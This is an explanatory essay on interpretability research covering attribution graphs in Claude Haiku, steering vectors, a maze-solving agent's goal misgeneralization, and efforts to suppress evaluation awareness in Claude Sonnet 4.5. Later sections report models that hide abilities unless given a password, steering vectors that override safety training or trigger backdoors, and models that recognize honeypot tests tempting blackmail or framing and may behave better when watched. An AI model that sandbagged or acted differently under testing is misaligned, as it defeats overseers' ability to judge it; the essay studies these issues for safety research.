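The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for Haiku's neurons that is easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, describes it. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLPs' outputs at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalizes having many features active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

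For a single prompt, the researchers then hold fixed where each attention head attends, and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. With these parts fixed, the input to any feature t is a plain sum,

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. (The prompt's tokens and the error nodes add their own terms.) An attribution graph draws each active feature as a node and each term a_s w_{s→t} as an edge. Ameisen and colleagues prune the weakest parts, which removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand, so that several features about Texas become one "Texas" group.

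The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from Haiku. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best substitute, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activations of a group in Haiku itself and recording the effect on later groups and on the answer. They say they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those prompts.

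### Replacing Texas with California

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt doesn't show which, because we would expect "Sacramento" either way.

In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that pushes the model to say some capital city. Both branches feed a "say Austin" group. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step.

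The graph therefore predicts that suppressing "Dallas" will weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues found this, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" should weaken "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas", and the later features again changed as predicted. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

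To replace the intermediate state, Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from the Oakland prompt. They then ran the Dallas prompt with "Texas" suppressed and "California" switched on at the strength needed to affect the answer. If "Texas" is a step on the way to the answer, Haiku should now answer "Sacramento", and it did. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this answer. The swap doesn't show how much that link contributes when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the memorized link and the route through "Texas" coexist.

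The answers alone show part of the structure, since a model that still names state capitals after "Dallas" is suppressed has evidently retained information about the question. The internal measurements also show that the effect of the suppression passed through "Texas" and left the other branch almost unchanged.

### Which of these results could have come out differently

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is built in. Suppose a "Texas" feature needs an input above 1 to switch on and receives 4, of which the "Dallas" features supply 3. If a researcher reverses the sign of the "Dallas" activations, their contribution becomes −3, the total falls to −2, and "Texas" switches off. The researchers used this same sum to draw the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas".

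The details of the intervention make this almost inevitable. In constrained patching, the researchers calculate what the MLPs would output if the chosen feature had its new value, force the MLPs to output exactly that up to a chosen layer, and let the network run normally from there. Ameisen and colleagues also keep each head's attention fixed at its values from the ordinary run. They say that direct connections are then "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the forced stretch ends at the layer where the later feature reads its input. The experiment can still test indirect effects. If A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a word, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, but the experiment can test whether C and the word's score also fall.

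On that standard, the drop in "Texas" after the loss of "Dallas" is weak evidence. The fall in "say Austin" and the change of answer are better evidence, because they depend on how Haiku uses the weakened "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions in bulk by ablating every feature in the graph one at a time, on 20 prompts, and measuring how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, which is respectable, though direct connections, where agreement is close to guaranteed, must account for some of it. They then disturbed the 18-layer model and its substitute in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So the predictions are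 less reliable further from the intervention, where testing them would be more informative.

This is partly why Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's actual output the most important source of validation. The output comes after the forced stretch, and researchers can read it without having to label it first. The best-known experiments with internal readouts therefore still rely on the model's answer to judge whether the graph is right.

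The model's answer also affects which internal results get reported. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers tried several end points for the forced stretch and kept the one with the largest effect. In the worked examples, that meant the largest drop in the score of the model's answer. This is a reasonable way to show that a feature matters, but the internal percentages from such a run are not independent of the output.

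### Suppressing a planned rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have written most of the second line before choosing a rhyming word, and Lindsey and colleagues expected that it had.

The graph instead pointed to the newline token between the two lines. There, features for words that rhyme with "it" helped activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku had written any of the second line. In the graph, the "rabbit" features promote two groups of features at later tokens. One group makes the model say "rabbit" at the end of the line, and the other responds before comparisons such as "like a" and helps to choose "like" in the middle. Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline should therefore weaken both groups, make "habit" the likelier ending, and change the words that lead up to it.

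Lindsey and colleagues describe the results mainly as changes in words:

- Suppressing the planned words, or injecting others, strongly changed the probability of the last word.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" (a planned word from another poem), at one token after another. This changed the ending only when they did it at the newline.
- Suppressing "rabbit" replaced the "like" in the middle of the line with a transition that suits "habit".
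- When Haiku rewrote the whole line, it restructured the sentence to reach the new word.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Another published line, written with "rabbit" injected, ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

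This experiment shows, largely from outputs, that Haiku chose its rhyme before writing the line. The intervention came before the first word of the line and changed the middle as well as the end. Prompting Haiku to end on "green" would not show when it chooses a rhyme on its own. The evidence is good for these poems, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

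### Strengths of up to 15 times

Many of these interventions were very strong. Grant and colleagues cite the Haiku study as an example of multiplying feature values by up to 15. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym when asked for the opposite of "small", in three languages. They set the "synonym" features to six times their value on an ordinary synonym prompt, though the answer began to change at about four times that value. Swapping in a place that is not a US state also required a stronger intervention than swapping in California.

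The researchers also had to suppress features strongly. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. A transcoder feature is never negative, so no prompt produces these values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they had to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Strong suppression could also be needed to overcome backup components like those in GPT-2, or the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

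If the features capture a small part of the real "Texas" representation, a large multiplier may just restore that representation to a natural strength. If instead the push carries Haiku far outside its natural states, the result is weaker evidence of how it normally answers. Measuring later features does not settle this, since a strong push changes them whether or not the route is natural. Liu and Chen detected planted pathways by checking whether later neurons stayed within their ordinary range. That check would address the question more directly than the activations of a few labeled groups.

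Internal readouts even make some unnatural states more of a problem. Grant and colleagues point out that a change v can leave the final output exactly as it was while altering the layers in between:

f(h + v) = f(h), although m(h + v) ≠ m(h),

where h is the state at the site, f is everything after it, and m is the part up to a later layer. Such a change can mislead a researcher whose claim is about the later layer.

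### What the output leaves out

The main gain from measuring inside the model is that a researcher can detect an effect that never reaches the answer, as the same formula shows. Haiku correctly completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The attribution graph shows the features for "4 + 5" pushing the model to say 9, while other features use the 9 as an intermediate step. A change that affected only the push towards 9 might leave the answer at 27, in which case an output test would not detect it.

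A group of features can also look unimportant when it isn't, because intervening on it at ordinary strength barely changes the answer. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group that promotes A as the second letter. This barely changed the score of "DAG", but the effect appeared when they made the intervention five times as strong. The group contains a single feature and works through a later group that promotes "DA".

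Measuring later features also helps to tell direct effects from mediated ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that one of Haiku's addition features, which responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, is also active in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it weakened later features for the sum, and this changed the prediction. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

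Path patching can separate direct from mediated effects while reading only the output, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2, but it needs a separate run for each route. Recording the later layers shows in one run which of them changed. It also shows where a computation splits. When Haiku computed 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final digit of either number weakened every later final-digit feature and left the features for the sum's rough size mostly intact. The effects on the answer were less consistent. Suppressing "ends in 6" gave 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92. Haiku's own explanation of how it got 95 was that it added the ones and carried the 1, which doesn't match what the features show.

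Reading the effect inside the model helps less with finding the order of steps than it may appear to. Activations flow only forwards through the layers, so finding that an intervention leaves earlier features unchanged, as in the synonym experiment, is no evidence about order. Researchers can also often find the order from the output. In the "DAG" prompt, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues forced the MLP outputs over longer and longer stretches of layers. They expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because forcing the outputs prevents the later groups from responding. Researchers can locate the mediating step this way while measuring only the score of "DAG".

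Some effects don't show up in either kind of readout. Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and given three options, it picks the right letter, but the graph shows little more than that the model attended to that letter. The graph doesn't explain how the model recognized 1945 as the answer, because the important steps happened in the choice of where to attend.

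### Training vectors to change later layers

A search such as DAS adjusts a patch until the network gives the answers the researcher wants, which is how it can find a wrong route. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed the desired answer from the search. They add a vector v to the residual stream at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In outline, the search is

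maximize ‖m(s(x) + v, x) − m(s(x), x)‖ with ‖v‖ = R,

where the fixed length R stops the vector from winning simply by being enormous. No output appears in the formula, and a single prompt x is enough.

The vectors Mack and Turner found produced coherent behaviors. Some overrode a model's safety training, some triggered backdoors (behaviors that someone had trained into the model to appear only on a secret cue), and some brought out abilities the model did not otherwise show. Mack and Turner report that random vectors of the same length usually only changed the wording of the model's normal answer. They take this as evidence that the trained vectors point along directions that matter to the network's structure.

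A vector trained to produce correct answers might supply the answers itself, but this one was trained without a target output. Mack later reported that a vector found with an improved training procedure raised a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23%. The model was password-locked, meaning that someone had trained it to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. One vector cannot hold the solutions to many different problems, so the ability was probably already in the model.

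But the score on MATH is a behavioral result, and so is every description of what these vectors do. The internal measure is used to find a vector, and then someone reads the text that the steered model writes. The internal measure alone could not show what a vector does, because one that scrambled the later layers would also score highly. The limit on the vector's length is the only part of the objective that favors states that prompts can produce. A reader of the post asked for a measure of how far the method elicits natural behaviors that were already there, which the size of the change in later layers does not provide.

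A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, trains a small network to predict how changes to the residual stream alter activations ten or more layers later. The directions the small network responds to serve as steering vectors, and removing the directions it writes in changes the larger model's behavior in predictable ways. This uses internal readouts more completely than a handful of labeled features does, because it models the response to many interventions at once. The final check is again a change in behavior.

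### The global workspace paper

Later work has kept this mixture. *circuit-tracer*, a public tool for building attribution graphs, lets users set features to any value and see how the model's output changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic look further inside the model. They argue that language models contain something like the global workspace that one neuroscience theory proposes for the brain, a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing is not.

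The researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers can then find a concept inside the model before the model mentions it, even if it never does.

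The lens reads internal states, but it defines their meaning by the words they tend to lead to. According to Anthropic, blocking these representations left Claude able to converse normally, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but it lost its higher-order abilities. On this account, the paper scores its main interventions at least partly by what the model could do, not by later activations alone. It is therefore better evidence that a small part of the network supports certain abilities than that internal readouts can replace outputs.

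### Where the labels come from

The strongest objection to internal readouts is about labels. The experiment measured only that suppressing one group of features lowered the activation of another. To conclude that Haiku worked out the state first, the researchers had to know that one group stands for Dallas and the other for Texas. They learned this from the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, which are inputs and outputs. The skeptic can say that the interpretation therefore still depends on behavior.

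The labels given to features are also sometimes wrong. Even in addition, where a feature's job is easy to describe, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They also chose twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a label like "say 'during'" covers more than any single feature does. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the mistakes must be for the many kinds of refusal features.

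Some of the internal evidence doesn't depend on labels. The correlation of 0.72 compares features identified by number, so it would be the same if every label were wrong. Such evidence can support claims about structure, such as the claim that one group of features affects the answer only through another. The objection applies to claims about what the features mean.

For those claims, the best reply is that a label can depend on behavior without depending on the behavior under test. A thermometer calibrated at known temperatures still gives a doctor new information about a patient. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped their features, mostly from texts unrelated to the prompt, before they measured the effects of any perturbation, so a wrong label could have led to a wrong prediction. The journal citation is the most persuasive case, because a label that fits two-digit sums led to the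 correct prediction that the year would change to 1998 in a setting that does not look like arithmetic. For addition, the researchers could also check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so a feature is unlikely to be mislabeled within that domain.

The reply is weaker when the experiment tests only one use of the feature. If the "California" features meant "about to name Sacramento", the swap on the Dallas prompt would have come out the same way. Testing them on a different question about the same state would distinguish the two interpretations. Anthropic reports a similar result for the workspace, where a representation of France let Claude recall the country's capital, currency or continent, depending on the task. A label that fits several such uses is hard to dismiss, though each use adds another answer that someone has to read.

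## A maze agent and its cheese: evidence about a goal

The edits to Othello-GPT and Haiku tested how a network works out its answers. In a 2023 study, researchers edited a network that controls a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze, to learn what goal it pursues. The network is tiny, but each edit to it corresponds to a change anyone could make to the maze, such as moving the cheese.

### Moving the cheese

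In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to a reward. The only reward came from reaching the cheese. The network has no memory. At each turn, it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs either a step or no movement.

In one version, the cheese was always in the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

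Their formal definition uses only behavior. Let τ be the path an agent takes. One way to predict τ is to assume that the agent pursues some reward R, and another is to assume that it follows a fixed policy d without any goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η says how plausible each R or d was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). The same formula shows which rewards best explain the path, though several may do so equally well. In another game, the agent ran to the end of each level instead of to a coin, which fits both "move right" and "go to the tall wall". Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to decide between them, and these favored "move right".

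Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse from the same project that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the corner did not always mean reaching the cheese, so the two goals earned different rewards. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

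Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would go to the cheese. It was more likely to go when the cheese was close to the corner, when the walk to the cheese was short, and when the straight-line distance to it was short. The straight-line effect would be strange in an efficient agent, for which only the length of the walk should matter. But the evidence for this effect is thin, since leaving out straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Among 13 agents trained with different cheese regions, the effect was absent in three and reversed in one.

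So moving the cheese was enough to show that the mouse has at least two destinations and that the layout of the maze affects which one it picks. (This works because the mouse has no way to behave differently when someone is testing it.)

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven in which the high values moved with it.

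They then replaced the activations of all eleven channels with those from a different maze. When the cheese in that maze was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The 40% is a larger effect than it seems, because many new cheese locations leave the best next step unchanged.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Patching the original eleven channels shifted the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every square of 30 mazes when the cheese locations differed, and 0.88% when they matched. Patching eleven other channels shifted them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The original eleven do depend on where the cheese is, but they either carry other information too or affect the mouse's actions in some other way.

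The best-known experiment changed only one activation. Mini and colleagues set one position in channel 55 to 5.5, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. For a target square s_t, they measured the effect with

P(s_t) = (π(a₀ | s₀) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^{1/t},

where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step from the i-th square on the route. P is therefore the typical probability of one correct step. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

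These figures are not success rates. A mouse that took the correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after detours. In the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that came before the paper, a reader asked how often the edit brought the mouse to a far corner. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

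Retargeting fails mostly for squares far from the route that the mouse already tends to take. In a later summary of the paper (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), P was about 0.9 for targets on the way to the top right corner and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route. Much of the 0.9 comes from the mouse's usual behavior without the edit. The edit raised P at every distance, by a factor of up to about five, so it attracts the mouse, but often not enough to overcome the mouse's tendency to head for the corner.

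### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also built a cheese vector. They recorded the whole layer with the mouse at the starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference. They then subtracted this vector at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its behavior incoherent.

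Let s(c, p) be the state of the layer with the cheese at c and the mouse at square p, and let ∅ mean that there is no cheese. With p₀ as the starting square, the edited state is

s(c, p) − [s(c, p₀) − s(∅, p₀)].

At the starting square, this equals s(∅, p₀), the state without cheese. The vector covers the entire layer and later layers depend on nothing else, so the edit there is exactly the same as removing the cheese from the picture. At any other square, the two are the same only if

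s(c, p) − s(∅, p) = s(c, p₀) − s(∅, p₀),

that is, if the cheese changes the layer in the same way wherever the mouse is. A close match in behavior is therefore evidence about how the layer represents cheese. It says less about whether the mouse is after cheese, which removing the cheese from the picture would also test.

A reader of the blog post argued that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would trivially remove it, so the same subtraction should keep working in later layers for as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. Finding the layer where it stops working would then show where planning begins, which would be a better use of the vector than showing that it works at one layer.

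### The same changes made to the maze

A second vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, computed it by comparing a maze with a copy in which a new corridor leads further into the corner. Each of the four internal edits imitates a change to the maze, so we can compare the edits with those changes.

| Internal edit | Change to the maze | How the results compare |
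|---|---|---|
| Patch eleven channels from another maze | Move the cheese | The mouse tends to go to the new location if it is near the top right corner and ignore it if it is far away |
| Raise one activation, or one in each of the eleven channels | Put the cheese at that square | Both attract the mouse, but real cheese attracts it more |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Remove the cheese | Identical behavior in some mazes, but different in others |
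| Add the top-right vector | Open a corridor towards the corner | Both make the mouse more likely to go to the corner |

The internal edits mostly have the same effects as changing the maze, but less reliably. Mini and colleagues infer from the second row that the network also tracks the cheese outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but raising a single value also only crudely imitates the effect of cheese on a channel. Like the impossible Othello boards, the resulting state is probably one that no maze produces, so the later layers may respond to it less strongly.

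Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the cheese vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If the network already detects it, a stronger signal may change nothing. The cheese vector also worked in another maze with the cheese in the same place, but usually not when the cheese was elsewhere, which fits his explanation.

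The internal edits add information about the network's parts. Changing channel 42 affected the mouse only in some areas of the maze, whereas changing channel 55 had a wider effect. According to Grietzer, different channels seem to feed different cheese-seeking computations, each active under slightly different conditions. Moving the cheese showed that the mouse's choice depends on context, but not whether one computation or several were responsible. The evidence for several computations is still preliminary, since the researchers say they do not yet understand how the later layers use any of these channels.

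A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), traced part of the mistake to channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. With the cheese in its training region, a high value in this channel meant that the mouse should go up, because the cheese was almost certainly in that direction. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the value was high, but the signal now pointed towards the corner, and going up usually did not lead to the cheese.

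In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's rate of finding it from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up. The result is weaker evidence about a goal, because a mouse that starts at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward push would probably help.

### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is

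A reader of the blog post asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode where the cheese is. If someone moves a person's keys and she goes to the new place, she has changed her belief about where they are, but she still has the goal of finding them. Moving the high value in channel 55 looks like the same kind of change.

Turner replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that normally follows the cheese, so moving the target counts as changing the motivation. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent, because such an agent makes complicated plans and it would be hard to predict how it would act after a given change to its beliefs.

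I think the reader's reading fits the results better, since the edits that worked resemble moving or hiding the cheese.

The distinction between a belief and a goal is also hard to test in this mouse, because the mouse uses the cheese's location only to go there. We can tell a belief from a goal when an agent uses the belief for more than one purpose, as Claude used its representation of France to name a capital or a currency.

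A goal claim therefore needs more than a state that researchers can edit to redirect action. An edit to a thermostat's temperature reading also redirects it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose three tests, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning:

- *Pre-commitment*: the state is present before the action begins.
- *Plasticity*: the same state leads to different actions when the environment calls for them.
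- *Persistence*: the state lasts through the action and guides it.

The maze experiments' strongest evidence is for plasticity. The same change to channel 55 led the mouse along whichever corridors reached the target, at least for targets near its usual route. But the mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. Nobody could block that route and see whether the mouse found another way to the same place, which would be the most direct test of a goal.

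The other two tests hardly apply. The network has no memory, so it works out the cheese's location again from the picture at every step. The researchers also repeated their edits at every step, so the edits cannot show that the mouse holds on to a target by itself. The experiments support the claim that the network has a movable target that guides its route, but they don't show that it has a goal in Bratman's sense.

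### Later searches for goals in trained agents

Later studies have looked for more of what having a goal involves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) read the plans of a box-pushing agent from its activations. When a plan sent two boxes to the same target, the agent changed it to send one of them elsewhere. This suggests that the agent evaluates the consequences of its plans, which the mouse experiments did not show.

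*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an edit closer to the one in the maze. The agent is given a goal and heads for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. The researchers made the representation of one patch of floor match the goal's, and the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. This is good evidence that similarity to the goal drives the agent's movements, though the edit may again have made the agent mistake the patch for the goal.

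Sen Sharma and colleagues applied their tests to Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model that writes code. Each prompt listed a few sub-tasks, such as checking for palindromes. When they copied the output of 122 attention heads from one run into a run in a different programming language, the model wrote code for the first run's sub-task in the second run's language. This worked up to 96% of the time, according to another language model that also gave credit for partial matches. They could usually read the next sub-task from these heads several tokens before the model began it, and a similar state lasted while the model wrote the code.

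Their explanation for this persistence resembles the mouse's situation. They propose that the model keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. The heads are also redundant, as in GPT-2. The model kept most of its ability when the researchers blocked the 122 heads from seeing the task, and its ability dropped sharply only when they blocked 250.

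Transplanting a sub-task into another language is stronger evidence of a goal than moving a high value in channel 55, because the same state produces quite different text. But the prompt states every sub-task, so the experiment shows where the model holds an instruction and doesn't show what the model would aim at without one.

Reading such a state doesn't guarantee control over it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that activations near the end of an agent's reasoning predicted how firmly it had settled on one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering, transplanting and ablating those activations did not reliably control the action. The length of the reasoning alone gave a correlation of 0.64, so the activations' predictive power may partly reflect something other than a decision. The researchers had no steering direction known to work in this model,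 so the failure may lie with the interventions they chose.

Tests that change only the environment can still find aims that nobody asked for. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They could also decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. To repeat the maze experiments in a language model, a researcher would need to find the internal state that draws the model to the key, then show that changing this state removes the attraction while the model still represents the key's location.

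## Steering a model that suspects it is being tested

The mouse's network responds only to the picture of the maze, so moving the cheese shows directly what the mouse would do in any maze like that one. Language models are harder to test because test prompts often look contrived, and a model that has learned to recognize contrived prompts may respond to them differently than to prompts from ordinary users. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's activations or answers depend on signs that someone is testing it. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

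If those signs make a model behave better, tests will make it look safer than it is. Developers already face this problem. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation for leaving out the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone, and it often remarked that the scenario was a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

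Anthropic and others have tried to get around this by suppressing the internal representation of being tested and running the same test again.

### What a test can't tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let h be the conversation so far, z any cues about the situation that reach the model, and π_θ(a | h, z) the probability that a model with disposition θ takes action a. A test E covers a finite set of conversations and brings its own cues. Suppose two dispositions, θ and θ′, lead to the same actions in every conversation and under every cue that the test includes, but to different actions elsewhere. If the tester's messages are o₁, o₂, … and the model's actions are a₁, a₂, …, the probability of a transcript h_t is

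P_θ(h_t) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

Only π_θ depends on the disposition, and it has the same value for θ and θ′ in every term, so the two models produce any given transcript with the same probability. No score computed from the transcripts can distinguish them, however often the tester repeats the test.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Any finite test leaves some inputs untried, whether or not the model responds to signs of testing. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes larger samples less useful. A tester who draws prompts at random from real use can estimate how often the model fails there. But if the model behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a test, adding more test-like prompts won't improve that estimate.

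Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another needs the guardrails to find its way. A third takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. All three pass the test. In deployment, the second fails because it gets lost, and the third fails because it prefers short routes.

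He also limits how much behavior can differ between testing and deployment. Let R stand for which of the two the model is in, with each equally likely, and let I(Z; R) measure how much the cues reveal about R. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any outcome. If the cues are just good enough for a model to guess correctly 55% of the time, I(Z; R) is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If they are good enough for 90%, the limit rises to 86 points. So one remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use.

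Steering leaves the cues in place and tries to change their effect. Testers would like to know f(x_real), the model's response to a real situation that offers the same temptation as the test. They can't create that situation without giving the model a real chance to do harm. So they compute

g(s(x_test) − λv, x_test),

where v is a vector that represents being tested, and λ is the strength with which they subtract it. The steered state stands in for a real situation. It is probably not the state that any real situation would produce, since Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost surely match no prompt.

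### Finding the vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on testing the model before its 2025 release, describes steering experiments of this kind. The main tests were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. The researchers wrote these to resemble scenarios used in training, which may have made them easier for the model to recognize.

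To look for changes during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one version of the model and compared its features in an early version and the final one. On the tests for misaligned behavior, several of the features that had increased most were about fake or fictional content. They picked out four features and labeled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text", and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots, they measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase there can't just reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

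The lists of increased features also contain "colons after JSON field names in schemas" and other formatting features, so the researchers used their own judgment about which labels mattered when they chose the four. Other features decreased, including one that responds to harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and another that responds to jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that training also made the model better behaved in ways unrelated to testing.

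Another comparison used only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens:

amplified scores = new + α (new − old).

With α at 1, this method exaggerates whatever changed between the old model and the new one. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the exaggerated model said more often, and earlier in its responses, that the scenario was a test, even in a case where Sonnet 4.5 didn't. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can detect a test without mentioning it. The evidence comes from output scores, which most users can't see.

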